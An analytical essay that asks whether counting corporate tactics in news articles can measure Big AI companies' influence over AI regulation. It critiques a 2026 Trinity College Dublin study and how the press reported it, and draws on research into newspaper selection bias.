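# Can news coverage validly measure corporate influence over AI policy?

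## What influence means and what a valid measure needs

Corporate influence over AI policy is the difference companies make to the laws, standards and enforcement decisions that govern artificial intelligence. Companies that build or sell AI systems lobby legislators, advise regulators, fund research and campaign in public. It is hard to establish how much this changes the rules, because much of this work happens in private and any rule has many causes.

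Some researchers have started to use news coverage to quantify the problem. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted 249 instances, across 100 news articles, of tactics that may enable companies to capture regulation. In Trinity College Dublin's news release, *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*, Angius said the work would help policymakers grasp "the extent and depth" of that capture. In the paper, however, Birhane and colleagues write that they do not seek to quantify how much capture occurs, and that their results do not address causal effects on regulation.

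The difference between those two statements matters for policy. Dür and De Bièvre (2008) point out in *The Question of Interest Group Influence* that lobbying may undermine the legitimacy of elected government if the same groups win constantly, so a legislator who trusts the numbers has good reason to act on them. But if the numbers mostly reflect what interests reporters, the legislator will aim reforms at whichever companies and tactics reporters cover. A news-based measure is a count or score of corporate influence that researchers make by coding news articles, which means sorting each article's contents into fixed categories. Whether the measure is valid, meaning whether it captures what it is said to capture, depends on what influence is.

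### Influence as a difference

The political scientist James March (1955) compared the role of influence in the study of decisions to that of force in the study of motion, and complained that influence had no obvious unit. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, starts from the common definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants from a decision and the decision itself. A causal relation implies a comparison with what would have happened without the cause. Let Y₁ be the policy a government adopts and Y₀ the policy it would have adopted without the actor. Influence is then the difference, Y₁ − Y₀.

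Suppose a parliament is debating a bill that requires outside audits of any software that ranks job applicants. The draft requires an audit every year. Tarnwick, an invented company that sells such software, wants one every three years. If the bill passes with a two-year interval, and would have passed with a one-year interval had Tarnwick stayed out of it, the company's influence is the extra year between audits. Anyone can read the two-year interval in the statute, but nobody can observe what parliament would have passed without Tarnwick.

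Campaigners face the same difficulty when they assess their own work. *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, which concerns campaigns for farmed animals, defines counterfactual impact as how much more likely a legislative success is with lobbying than without it. Dür and De Bièvre explain that estimating such a quantity requires an explicit model of how the decision came about, and that the more closely the model fits one case, the harder it is to generalise.

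Under this definition, a company can also lose and still have had influence. For example, audit firms might press for an audit every six months and be set to get it until Tarnwick lobbies against them. The bill then passes with the one-year interval in the original draft. Tarnwick did not get the three-year interval it wanted, but without its lobbying the bill would have required audits twice as often.

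### Five things that are easier to see

Because researchers cannot observe Y₀, they tend to measure activity, spending, access, visibility or preference attainment instead. Each is at least partly observable, and each can occur when influence is zero. In every case below, the audit bill would have passed in the same form if Tarnwick had done nothing.

Activity is the number of things a company does to sway a decision. If Tarnwick sends forty letters to a committee that settled the audit interval the week before, its activity is high but the letters have no influence on that decision. *How To Measure Interest Group Influence*, a paper on Italy's professional orders and the liberalisation of 2006, rejects counts of this kind because the number of times one party presses another has no immediate correlation with the result. Dür adds that groups lobby for other reasons too, such as attracting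 members or keeping existing ones happy. Counts can also understate influence. The European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any reform of the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's system of farm support, so farmers may shape a proposal without writing a letter about it.

Spending measures what a company puts into a policy contest, but not whether it changes the outcome. Tarnwick pays for a million-euro advertising campaign in the districts of legislators who have already promised to vote for the three-year interval. They would have voted for it without the campaign.

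Access is contact with decision-makers, such as a meeting or a seat on an expert group. Tarnwick has access if its chief executive gets an hour with the minister, even if the minister then sends the draft on unchanged. Access is a plausible step towards influence, and officials record some of it, so it is tempting to measure access instead. Dür and De Bièvre complained that much European research had asked why some groups get access "rather than tackling the question of influence head on".

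Visibility is how often an actor or a tactic appears in the news. A chief executive's warning that a bill will drive employers abroad can appear in twelve newspapers without changing a vote. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which journalists quoted corporate actors far more than anyone else, with no civil society voice among the 25 most quoted. They also cite an analysis of the *New York Times*'s AI coverage in which tech company representatives supplied 67% of the quotes and civil society 6%. These figures are good evidence about whom journalists quote. Companies may well turn that attention into influence, since campaigning in public is one recognised way to move policy, but the counts don't measure whether they do.

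Preference attainment is how close the final policy comes to what an actor asked for, whatever the cause. Of the five, it is the closest to influence and so the easiest to mistake for it. In this case, Tarnwick gets the full three-year interval because the finance ministry had decided that it could not pay inspectors to read audit reports more often. The company gets everything it wanted without having affected the decision. Public opinion can also produce the policy a group wants, and Dür and De Bièvre warn that a group whose position voters already support will look more powerful than it is. A company that bluffs by asking for ten years when it would be content with three can look weak when it gets three. For reasons like these, some scholars prefer to say that preference attainment measures success rather than influence.

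### Why capture is the stronger claim

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him and counts AI among the sectors most exposed to capture, because the technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

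Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more evidence than Stigler did. On their test, anyone who alleges capture has to:

- offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry acted, with intent, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

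The last requirement is roughly a demonstration of influence, so a claim of capture includes a claim of influence. Suppose Tarnwick notices that the audit bill, as worded, would cover any office spreadsheet that sorts names, and persuades the committee to fix the definition. That is influence, but most people would consider it helpful. A rule can also suit the industry without the industry having influenced it. Carpenter and Moss list bureaucratic drift, coincidence and mistakes as possible causes. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter's chapter in the same volume, reports that several generations of statistical research have found that regulators' decisions correlate with industry's wishes, but that few of those studies could distinguish capture from ordinary representation or from a real overlap between public and private interests.

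A capture mechanism is a tactic or arrangement said to enable capture, such as lobbying or the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate. Finding one gives reason to suspect capture. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, describes the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw US offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Investigators documented bribery and excessive gifts there, so the mechanisms were plainly present. Critics had attributed the agency's preference for energy production to capture, but Christopher Carrigan, a contributor to the volume, found that this preference had broad public support.

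Written evidence can mislead in a similar way. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate attorney, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator in the United States. Olney predicted that the commission would eventually come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof of regulatory capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it is only one interested observer's prediction and not direct evidence of what the commission went on to do. Likewise, a lobbyist's boast quoted in a news article is not direct evidence of influence.

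Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may lead researchers to miss real cases of capture, and judge that false diagnoses are currently the more common error. The public interest is also hard to define. In an essay on ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the intent of enacted statutes as the standard, but concedes that society has not agreed on the measurements or warning signs that would identify capture. That standard is of limited help with AI, where many of the disputes concern laws that legislatures have not yet passed. Capture also comes in degrees. In its weak form, industry pressure reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off with the rules than without them. In its strong form, the public would do better to scrap or replace the rules. A tally of mechanisms cannot distinguish the two forms.

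### What a measure has to pass

Methodologists use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a measure is valid. None of them settles the matter alone.

A measure has content validity if it covers the whole concept, and influence is a broad concept. Dür distinguishes four channels: direct lobbying, campaigns aimed at public opinion, efforts to affect who becomes a decision-maker, and structural power, where officials adjust policy because they fear that firms will invest elsewhere. Influence can also act when officials set the agenda, make a decision, or implement it. A directive may pass with hardly any lobbying because companies shaped the proposal before it was published, and a measure confined to the legislative debate would give those companies a score near zero. Structural power is even harder to measure from news coverage, since there may be no event to report.

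One response is to measure only part of influence. *How To Measure Interest Group Influence* divides influence into six forms, by policy stage and by whether a group wants change or wants to prevent it, and treats only resistance to change while the decision is being made as quantifiable. This makes the indicator more accurate, but it covers less of what people mean by influence.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If Tarnwick ranks first among ten companies in both a news count and a survey of officials, we should be more confident in both measures. How much more depends on whether they could share a mistake. Dür notes that expert ratings may just repeat accepted beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful. If the officials read the same newspapers as the researchers, their answers could agree closely with the news count without adding any information.

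Criterion validity is agreement with a trusted benchmark, as when doctors check a quick test against a slower, more accurate one. Influence has no such benchmark, because every method has to estimate Y₀. Benchmarks do exist for some easier quantities, such as access. A researcher can check how well news coverage measures access by comparing the meetings newspapers report with those a ministry logs.

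Reliability is whether different coders, or the same coder twice, get the same result from the same material. Researchers usually express it as a coefficient of agreement. Without it, scores partly reflect who did the reading. But a reliable measure can still be invalid. Two coders who count how often Tarnwick's name appears in a pile of articles will agree almost perfectly, but they would still be wrong to label the total "influence". According to *How To Measure Interest Group Influence*, researchers who extract policy positions from political texts generally regard hand-coding as valid but not very reliable, and automated word-counting methods as reliable but not very valid.

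Selection bias is error that arises because the cases observed differ systematically from the cases that exist. If Tarnwick makes ten private calls and holds one press conference, and only the press conference reaches the papers, even a careful coder will record that the company works through publicity. Coding more articles would reduce random error but not this bias. Academic research can have the same problem. Dür suspects that detailed case studies of lobbying lean towards the most contentious decisions, which attract the most public attention. He adds that researchers who find no trace of lobbying then tend to conclude, mistakenly, that there was none.

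### Four uses of news

How much these requirements matter depends on how a researcher uses the articles. News can serve four purposes, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

1. To show that a tactic exists. One accurate report is enough. If a newspaper documents that Tarnwick offered a job to the official drafting the audit bill, then companies do sometimes make such offers.

2. To describe how people talk about a tactic or a rule. This takes a spread of articles wide enough to hold the main arguments, and coders who sort them consistently. When Birhane and colleagues report that "red tape" is a recurring argument against AI regulation, the claim is about language in the coverage, so it can hold even if the coverage gives a lopsided picture of events.

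3. To estimate how common a tactic is. Here the lopsidedness matters. The researcher also needs to know the detection rate, the share of events of a given kind that a source records, or at least to have grounds for thinking that the rate is similar for the tactics, companies or years under comparison. A rise in reported lobbying may mean more lobbying or more reporters on the subject.

4. To show that a tactic worked. This requires evidence about Y₀, the rule that would have emerged without the company. A single article can sometimes supply it, for example when a reporter obtains two drafts of the audit bill and the email from Tarnwick that arrived between them, along with testimony that the committee had meant to leave the text alone. A thousand articles which mention that Tarnwick lobbied, added together, still leave Y₀ unknown.

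## The 2026 study that counted corporate capture in 100 news articles

The count of 249 comes from a paper by Birhane and six colleagues at Trinity College Dublin, the University of Edinburgh, Delft University of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. They posted it on 7 May 2026 and presented it in Montreal that June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They use "Big AI" to mean the companies that develop and deploy large-scale AI systems.

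The team wanted a complete list of the tactics that might let these companies capture regulation, so that policymakers and the public could recognise and challenge them. Advocacy groups and scholars had described many tactics, but the team knew of no clear classification that covered them all. They built one and used it to code 100 news articles, to check that it worked and to count how often each tactic appeared.

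### How the team built its taxonomy

The team used design science research, in which researchers study a problem by building something meant to help with it and revising it as they learn. They built a taxonomy, or classification scheme. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news stories they had come across in their own reading. They kept stories that bore directly on AI regulation and offered clear evidence from a reputable outlet. They left out opinion pieces and reports with unsubstantiated claims.

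The experts also read academic work on capture and reports by civil society groups, some of which concerned older industries. For example, they cite a 2014 review by Emily Savell and colleagues that lists information manipulation, threats and financial incentives among the tobacco industry's tactics against marketing rules. They drafted a list of mechanisms from the news and the literature, tried it on articles and revised it.

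They judged each draft by whether it covered the tactics in the news as fully as possible without overlap, and whether a group of experts could interpret its definitions consistently. While revising, they added two mechanisms, "Government adopting industry framing" and "Conflation of public and private interest". They also added a "No capture" option, which coders could choose when an article contained no mechanism.

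The final taxonomy has 27 mechanisms in five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Attempts to change the positions or decisions of officials | Lobbying; private meetings; political contributions; economic coercion of government |
| Conflicting involvement | Conflicts of interest that come with a position | Revolving door; direct involvement in rulemaking; officials' ownership of a stake in a company |
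| Market influence | Cooperation with other market actors, or pressure on them | Standard setting in consortia; standard setting via monopoly; corralling smaller firms to oppose a policy; economic coercion of competitors |
| Elusion of law | Conduct against the letter or spirit of the law | Disregarding existing laws; misinterpreting laws; relocating development and labour; exploiting weak jurisdictions; retaliation; bribery |
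| Epistemic and discourse influence | Shaping knowledge or public debate | Sponsoring events; funding research and education; public campaigns; hyping technologies; playing victim; undermining risks; speculative studies; ethics washing; government adopting industry framing; conflating public and private interest |

Some of the distinctions are narrow. A conversation with an official counts as lobbying if its purpose is to influence a decision, but as a private meeting if it takes place outside the channels that lobbying transparency laws cover. A company that ignores a legal requirement is disregarding the law, while one that adopts a convenient reading to avoid the requirement is misinterpreting it. In a few mechanisms, the main actor is a government. For instance, officials adopt industry framing when they repeat industry's positions and dismiss or ignore others.

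Suppose Reuters reports that Tarnwick, the invented maker of hiring software, skipped a legally required audit, and that its chief executive complained in a speech that regulators are treating the company unfairly. Coders would probably record two instances, "Disregard existing laws" and "Playing victim", because an instance in this study is one mechanism in one article. If the chief executive added that audits stifle innovation, coders would record that argument as a narrative, which the team counted separately.

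### Two sets of articles

The 100 coded articles come from two sets, which the team selected in very different ways.

To test the taxonomy, Birhane and colleagues drew the first set, DS1, by picking 25 articles at random from a pool of 100 that the experts had collected and shared in a private discussion forum. This pool is not the same as the 100 articles that the team eventually coded. The random draw prevented anyone from choosing the 25 that best suited the taxonomy, but it could not correct any slant in the pool, which the team says it had deliberately filled with articles about regulation and narrative capture. Because the same group's reading had supplied both the taxonomy and the test articles, a good fit was likely from the start.

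The second set, DS2, contains 75 articles that the team found through a systematic search. They chose three periods that included four events in the development of AI regulation. October 2023 to February 2024 included the first global AI summit, in the UK, and the trilogues on the EU's AI Act, which are closed negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. April to June 2024 included the second summit, in Seoul, and January to March 2025 included the third, in Paris. The team then narrowed the search results in six steps.

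1. They searched Google News for "artificial intelligence policy" together with "usa", "eu" or "uk". The three searches returned 10,691, 8,106 and 5,832 results, or 24,629 in all.
2. They removed duplicates and kept a single outlet, the wire service Reuters.
3. They kept only articles with at least one of 17 terms in the title, which left 683. Eight of the terms are company names, such as "nvidia" and "openai", and two more are "musk" and "ceo". The other seven include "summit", "antitrust" and "regulat*", which matches any word that begins with those letters.
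4. They read the titles and applied the same tests of relevance and credibility as before, which left 181.
5. They sampled 75 of these, with a fixed number for each period: 26 from the first, 16 from the second and 33 from the third. They set the numbers according to how many results the search had returned for each period.
6. They read the full texts and replaced near-duplicates, along with articles that turned out not to cover AI regulation, with others from the same period.

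The team chose Reuters because it scored 1.00 in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines the judgements of expert sources, including professional fact-checkers, into one score from 0 to 1 for each of 11,520 news domains. Lin and colleagues designed the scores to measure journalistic quality for research on misinformation. A high score is a good reason to believe what Reuters reports, but it doesn't indicate which corporate tactics Reuters reports on.

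This procedure improves on DS1. Birhane and colleagues publish the search terms, the periods and the number of articles left after the main cuts, so other researchers could repeat the search or change one step and see how the results change. The steps still limit what the coders could find, because a tactic that Reuters rarely mentions in stories with such titles will rarely appear in the counts.

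Two members of the team coded each article independently. They copied out the passage that supported each mechanism and described any narrative in their own words. Their initial coding matched exactly for only 21 of the 100 articles, so they compared notes and agreed on a final set of labels. They dropped any label for which one coder still thought the evidence insufficient. The 249 instances are those that remained after this discussion.

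### What they counted

The coders found 79 instances of capture in DS1, the experts' own selection, and 170 in DS2, the Reuters sample, or about 3.2 and 2.3 per article. Every DS1 article contained at least one mechanism, as expected from how the team assembled the pool. In DS2, the coders found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 articles and marked the other 11 "No capture". The DS2 result is more informative, although the team had already discarded articles that did not cover AI regulation.

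Epistemic and discourse influence was the most common category, with at least one of its mechanisms appearing in 55 of the 100 articles. It had the most chances to appear because it contains ten of the 27 mechanisms. Elusion of law came next. Within it, Birhane and colleagues report 17% for "Disregard existing laws" and 14% for "Misinterpret laws", mostly in connection with antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

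The study does not state what the 17% for "Disregard existing laws" and the 14% for "Misinterpret laws" are percentages of, but its other figures rule out shares of all 249 instances. The ten most frequent mechanisms account for half of the instances, or about 124. The revolving door has 10 instances and is not among the ten, so each of the ten must have at least 10. If the two percentages were shares of all instances, those two mechanisms would have about 77 instances between them. The other eight would add at least 80, bringing the total to at least 157.

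The two figures are most likely shares of the 100 articles, like most of the other percentages in the results. If so, the two mechanisms account for 31 instances, or about one in eight. A reader who took the figures as shares of all instances would think the proportion was nearly one in three.

The study's most original result is the prominence of elusion of law. Birhane and colleagues point out that earlier work tended to divide capture into two kinds, control of information and influence on policymaking, and that breaking or bending existing law fits neither. They argue that repeated violations call enforcement into question and could leave the industry in practice beyond regulators' reach. That is plausible where violations go unpunished, but a violation often becomes news because a regulator has investigated or fined the company. Such an article may be evidence that the regulator is doing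 its job.

The coders found the revolving door in ten articles, six in DS1 and four in DS2. Six cases were in the United States, three in the UK and one in France. In four of the ten, two in the United States and two in the UK, a public official held a stake in a company while in office. These are specific reports about identifiable people, so they are good evidence that such conflicts occur, but they are too few to support a comparison between countries. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the DS1 articles but in only 3% of those from Reuters, and a gap that wide makes both figures doubtful as estimates of how common lobbying is.

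The team also compared the three periods and found an average of about two mechanisms per article in the first two and about three in early 2025. Birhane and colleagues report substantial growth in epistemic and discourse influence and conclude that how companies frame AI is becoming more important. These data are weak evidence of a trend because there are only three periods, the middle one has 16 articles, and each surrounds a different event. The Paris summit may simply have drawn more speeches about regulation than the Seoul summit did.

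### The arguments in the coverage

Coders judged that 49 of the 100 articles, 13 in DS1 and 36 in DS2, contained at least one narrative that rationalised capture. The team sorted these narratives by hand into 11 recurring arguments.

The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. "Red tape", the complaint that rules are excessive, unnecessary or out of date, appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race, were third. Competitiveness appeared in 12 articles, and the complaint that existing rules are unclear or fragmented in 7. Rarer arguments included calls to let the technology mature before regulating it, claims that lawmakers do not understand it, and proposals for companies to regulate themselves.

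News articles suit this part of the study best. The main arguments appeared in both sets of articles, but how often depended on which articles were selected. "Red tape" appeared in 28% of DS1 articles and 11% of DS2 articles, and the argument about innovation appeared in 24% and 13%.

The coding also does not show whether an argument was sound. A company that complains that two rules contradict each other may be right, but the counts do not distinguish a valid complaint from a pretext.

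Some narratives tended to appear alongside particular mechanisms. "Government adopting industry framing" occurred in eight of the 12 articles with the competitiveness argument. "Red tape" occurred with lobbying in six articles and with private meetings in six. Birhane and colleagues suggest that public campaigns often run in parallel with quieter activity, such as direct contact with officials. This is possible, but some of the overlap may come from the coding. If a minister says that strict rules will make Europe less competitive, a coder can record the remark as both the competitiveness narrative and government adopting industry framing. The two would then occur together even if no company's campaign was linked to the minister's views.

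### The limits they state and the emergency they declare

Birhane and colleagues caution that their results do not address effects on regulation, and that they cannot assess the impact of regulators' entanglement with companies. They acknowledge that sampling bias and changes in Reuters' reporting style may have affected the results, and that news organisations are themselves open to capture. They think a larger study should compare news agencies from different regions and cultures.

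Their conclusion is much stronger. They write that the findings show "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture", and they call the industry's power "so corrosive that policymakers ought to treat it as an emergency". In the abstract, they use "emergency" to describe the extent and breadth of capture by companies and governments together.

The data give some support to "breadth", if it means that companies use many kinds of tactic in many areas of law. But "depth" suggests that regulation has moved a long way towards the industry's interests, and the team did not collect data on where regulation stood before or after any of the events.

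A defender of the paper could reply that its call for an emergency response rests on more than the 249 instances, because Birhane and colleagues also review earlier investigations. One is by Camille Schyns of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU. She concluded from documents the group had obtained that tech companies had weakened safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their main AI products. Such evidence could justify alarm regardless of the news count, but then the case for an emergency depends on how good those investigations are, and the count adds little to it.

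The practical proposals do not depend on the count either. Birhane and colleagues favour binding rules for contact between government and industry, more transparency in rulemaking, declarations of conflicts of interest, and independent audits of AI systems. They write that their qualitative account of the mechanisms, and only "to a lesser extent the frequency" with which the news reports them, points to places for resistance. Most journalists who covered the study emphasised the frequency more than the mechanisms.

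### How universities and the press described the study

On 18 May 2026, Trinity College Dublin announced the study under a headline about a "significant threat to rule of law", and quoted Birhane calling it "an urgent call to action". Edinburgh published its own account the same day. Both universities described 249 "cases fitting capture patterns", which is a fair summary, but they incorrectly wrote that all 100 articles had appeared around the four events. Only the 75 from Reuters were selected on that basis. The other 25 came from the experts' own collection.

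Edinburgh's account has a more serious error. *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, from the university's Generative AI Laboratory (GAIL), reported that "narrative capture" was one of the most prevalent mechanisms and defined it as attempts to influence "the position or decisions of public officials and regulations". The paper's taxonomy has no category called narrative capture. The nearest is epistemic and discourse influence, which concerns knowledge and public debate. GAIL's definition nearly matches the paper's definition of a different category, direct influence on policy. GAIL therefore presented a finding about public debate as one about pressure on officials.

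Two days later, Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of 'Big Tobacco and Big Pharma'* (2026), a report in a Scottish current affairs magazine, repeated the error. Robinson (2026), in *'Big AI' is subverting regulations just like tobacco and oil firms*, an article for the technology news site The Register, combined the two meanings of narrative capture, describing it as both steering the discussion and influencing officials' decisions. He wrote that the 100 stories covered the four events, whereas the universities had claimed only that the stories appeared around them. He also reported that the study had identified lobbying and the revolving door as common tools, but in the Reuters sample lobbying appeared in about two articles out of 75 and the revolving door in four.

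Both headlines also compared AI companies with older industries, Robinson's with tobacco and oil and Holyrood's with tobacco and pharmaceuticals. Birhane and colleagues write that many of the mechanisms mirror strategies from those industries. But they drew on research about them when building the taxonomy, and they did not code any coverage of tobacco or oil companies. The study shows that a taxonomy based partly on older industries' tactics also fits reports about AI companies. It does not test whether AI companies use those tactics as often or as successfully as the older industries did.

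Some coverage of the study left out its caveats. GAIL quoted a member of the team who said "we cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens, although the first "certainly seems to hint at the latter". Holyrood printed the remark in full and attributed it to Zeerak Talat, an Edinburgh co-author. Robinson included the paper's warning about an emergency but none of its limitations.

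Specialist readers could also mistake mechanisms of capture for capture itself. Yokota (2026), in *From 'Merchants of Doubt' to 'Captors of Regulation'*, an essay for Japan's Institute for Social Vision Design, wrote that the team had found 249 "instances of regulatory capture". The coders had recorded mechanisms and did not try to establish whether capture followed.

### What other researchers can use

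Yokota's essay is also an early example of how the study can be useful. His institute runs a project on how organisations produce and maintain public ignorance, and he used the taxonomy to compare the tactics of AI companies with those of the tobacco and oil industries. He planned to reinterpret the project's 17 existing case studies in the same terms. A shared vocabulary makes such comparisons easier. Two groups that both use transparency laws to distinguish lobbying from private meetings can at least tell whether they are describing the same thing. Birhane and colleagues call the taxonomy a "living resource" and expect others to revise it.

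They also published the template that their coders filled in for each article. It has space for a supporting excerpt beside every mechanism, so a reader with the completed forms could check each label against the words that prompted it. It also keeps each coder's original choices separate from the labels the pair later agreed on, so researchers can measure disagreement. Researchers could adapt the template for parliamentary testimony or released emails.

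However, the template has no field for the policy outcome. In the Tarnwick example, a coder could record that the company lobbied against yearly audits, but not the audit interval in the draft bill or the final law. The template also has no field for the company, so a researcher who wanted to know which firms appeared most often would have to go back to the excerpts. Two or three extra columns would make the data far more useful for studying influence, although filling them in would require sources other than the article.

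Birhane and colleagues hope that others will use their results to form hypotheses about how the mechanisms relate to regulatory outcomes. Competitiveness arguments overlap with governments' adoption of industry framing, so one hypothesis is that officials take up these arguments after companies press them to. Testing this would require knowing who used the arguments first. If ministers were warning about competitiveness before the companies began their campaign, the companies may have been repeating the ministers.

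## Which events reach the news and which do not

A count of corporate tactics in the news depends on how often companies use each tactic and on the detection rate, which is the share of those uses that end up in a published story. For any one kind of event:

reported events = true events × detection rate

Suppose AI companies hold 100 private meetings with officials in a year and face 10 lawsuits for breaking existing laws. If reporters find out about 1% of the meetings and 90% of the lawsuits, the year's news covers one meeting and nine lawsuits. Even if the stories are accurate and counted correctly, lawsuits look nine times as common as meetings, although meetings are ten times as common as lawsuits.

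The order reversed in the example above because one detection rate was 90 times the other. A low detection rate alone would not have reversed it. If reporters had found 5% of the meetings and 5% of the lawsuits, ten years of news would contain about 50 meetings and 5 lawsuits, and the ratio would be right. *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004) makes the same point about protests, that a sample of 5% of events would be no problem if it were truly representative.

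Researchers then select from the events that the news reports. *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* (Ortiz, Myers and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes the events that happen, the smaller set that at least one newspaper reports, and the still smaller set that reaches a researcher's dataset. To enter the Reuters sample that Birhane and colleagues coded, an event had to become a Reuters story, the story's title had to pass their filters, and the story had to be among the 75 they drew from the remaining 181. The final draw did not favour any tactic, but the first two steps could easily have done so.

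Some events also produce more than one story. A lawsuit can make news when someone files it, when the judge rules and when the loser appeals. The team replaced nearly identical articles but counted mechanisms per article, so separate reports on one long case could each add to the total.

### Comparing newspapers with police records

To measure the share of events that the news covers, researchers need a list of events from another source. Sociologists who study protest have used police records. *Images of Protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and on three national television networks. *Finding Collective Events* (Maney and Oliver, 2001) reports that the records contained more than 3,000 demonstrations. The media covered only a small fraction of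 them.

Few demonstrations reach the news, but the exact share is uncertain. A draft of *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) puts the share of Washington demonstrations that received any media attention at roughly 2%. But the draft still has blanks where other statistics belong, and it describes 635 coded news reports of protests. If only 2% of some 3,000 demonstrations had made the news, each covered demonstration would have received about ten reports, which seems high. The figure suggests that coverage was rare, but it is not a reliable estimate of the exact rate.

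Other comparisons produced higher rates. *How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (Oliver and Myers, 1999) found 382 public events, from protests to street parties, in one year of police records from a small US city, and the local newspapers covered 32% of them. Earl and colleagues list studies that found rates of about half in four Swiss cities and in Madison, Wisconsin, and much lower rates in Washington and Minsk. National papers also miss much of what local papers report. A 1977 study that Maney and Oliver cite found that the *New York Times* had covered 18.3% of the protests that local newspapers reported in 43 US cities. *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print* (Myers and Caniglia, 2004) found that the *Times* and the *Washington Post* together covered fewer than half of the civil disorders that newspapers across the country recorded in 1968 and 1969.

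Detection rates vary too much for a rate from one place to be applied to another. The events that reached the news also differed from those that did not. In Washington, the best predictors of coverage were a demonstration's size and whether its issue was already getting heavy media attention. In Oliver and Myers' city, the newspapers favoured events that were large, involved conflict, had business sponsors or took place in central locations. Ortiz and colleagues add that reporters' regular beats lead them to some events and away from others.

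Corporate tactics also differ in how likely they are to reach the news. A lawsuit is a conflict between named parties, and it leaves a document at a courthouse that reporters may visit every day. A phone call between Tarnwick and the official drafting the audit bill leaves no public trace. Lobbyists often prefer to avoid coverage, which protesters usually want. The detection rate for private lobbying is therefore probably lower than the rate for protests, although we can't estimate how much lower from protest research.

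Protest researchers disagree about how much newspapers' selection of events matters. Earl and colleagues think scholars can use newspaper data with care, because the basic facts in published stories tend to be accurate and several studies found that national papers selected events in a fairly stable way. They also cite Jackman and Boyd's 1979 study of coups and collective violence in 30 African countries. Jackman and Boyd expected serious selection bias, but after they allowed for differences in how their sources coded events, the remaining bias did not change their estimates.

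Ortiz and colleagues reviewed much of the same research and concluded that newspaper data often fall short of acceptable standards. They argued that the bias varies between outlets, places and periods, so statistical corrections could make matters worse. Their caution suits the study of corporate influence better, because the reassuring results concern events such as riots and coups, which happen in public and which several sources are likely to notice. Many attempts to influence a regulator happen in private, and only the people involved see them.

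### What a wire service covers

Reuters is a wire service, a news agency that sells its stories to newspapers and broadcasters in many countries, and to banks, traders and other business clients. These customers want fast, accurate news that is useful far from where it happened. A court ruling against Google or a minister's speech at a summit fits that description, but a junior official's third meeting with Tarnwick usually does not. So Reuters probably reports formal decisions and the largest companies more fully than routine contact between officials and smaller firms.

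Where wire services have staff also affects which events get reported. Ortiz and colleagues describe a 1975 study by Danzger, which found that cities with a wire service office tended to have more reported disorders than cities without one. Similarly, if no wire service has a reporter at a state legislature debating an AI bill, intense lobbying there could produce very few stories.

Birhane and colleagues chose Reuters based on a quality score. Protest researchers would see that score as evidence about description bias, which is error in how an outlet reports the events it covers, and not about selection bias, which comes from the choice of events to cover. An outlet could report every event it covers accurately and still miss almost all the others.

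An advantage of using a single outlet is that the mix of newsrooms stays the same from one period to the next. Researchers have done this before. Earl and colleagues describe two datasets of political events built by coding Reuters articles automatically.

Adding outlets would help, but perhaps not in proportion to their number. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) studied 1,364 US news websites from 2018 to 2026 and found that two sites with the same owner shared about 20 times as much information about which events they covered as chance would predict. Many outlets also republish wire copy. If ten websites carry the same Reuters report of a Tarnwick lawsuit, the lawsuit is still only one detected event. A researcher would therefore do better to add outlets that have different owners and do their own reporting.

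### What the search let through

The search itself, which began with Google News, removed further events. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) avoided Google News in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, citing research that such aggregators favour recent items from popular outlets, lean slightly left and offer a limited view of the world. They used GDELT, a database of online news from many countries, but could retrieve the text of only 42,853 articles from 163,314 relevant links (26%), mostly because the rest were behind paywalls or no longer online. Free articles may differ from paid ones in ways that matter, since business readers often pay for detailed policy news.

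Next, Birhane and colleagues compiled 17 title terms from the titles that their search had found, so the terms reflect words that were already prominent in that coverage. The list includes eight company names but not "Anthropic" or "Alphabet", although the team's definition of Big AI includes both companies. It includes "antitrust" and "regulat*", but not "lobby", "law", "bill", "lawsuit", "privacy" or "copyright".

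The filter would keep the invented headline "Regulator fines Tarnwick over skipped audit" because it contains the word "regulator". Another invented headline, "Tarnwick lobbied ministers over audit bill, emails show", contains none of the 17 terms, so the team would never have read the story. A story about lobbying by Meta would pass because of the company's name. The filter therefore removes more stories about lobbying by trade associations, start-ups and companies outside the list, and keeps more stories in which a regulator acts.

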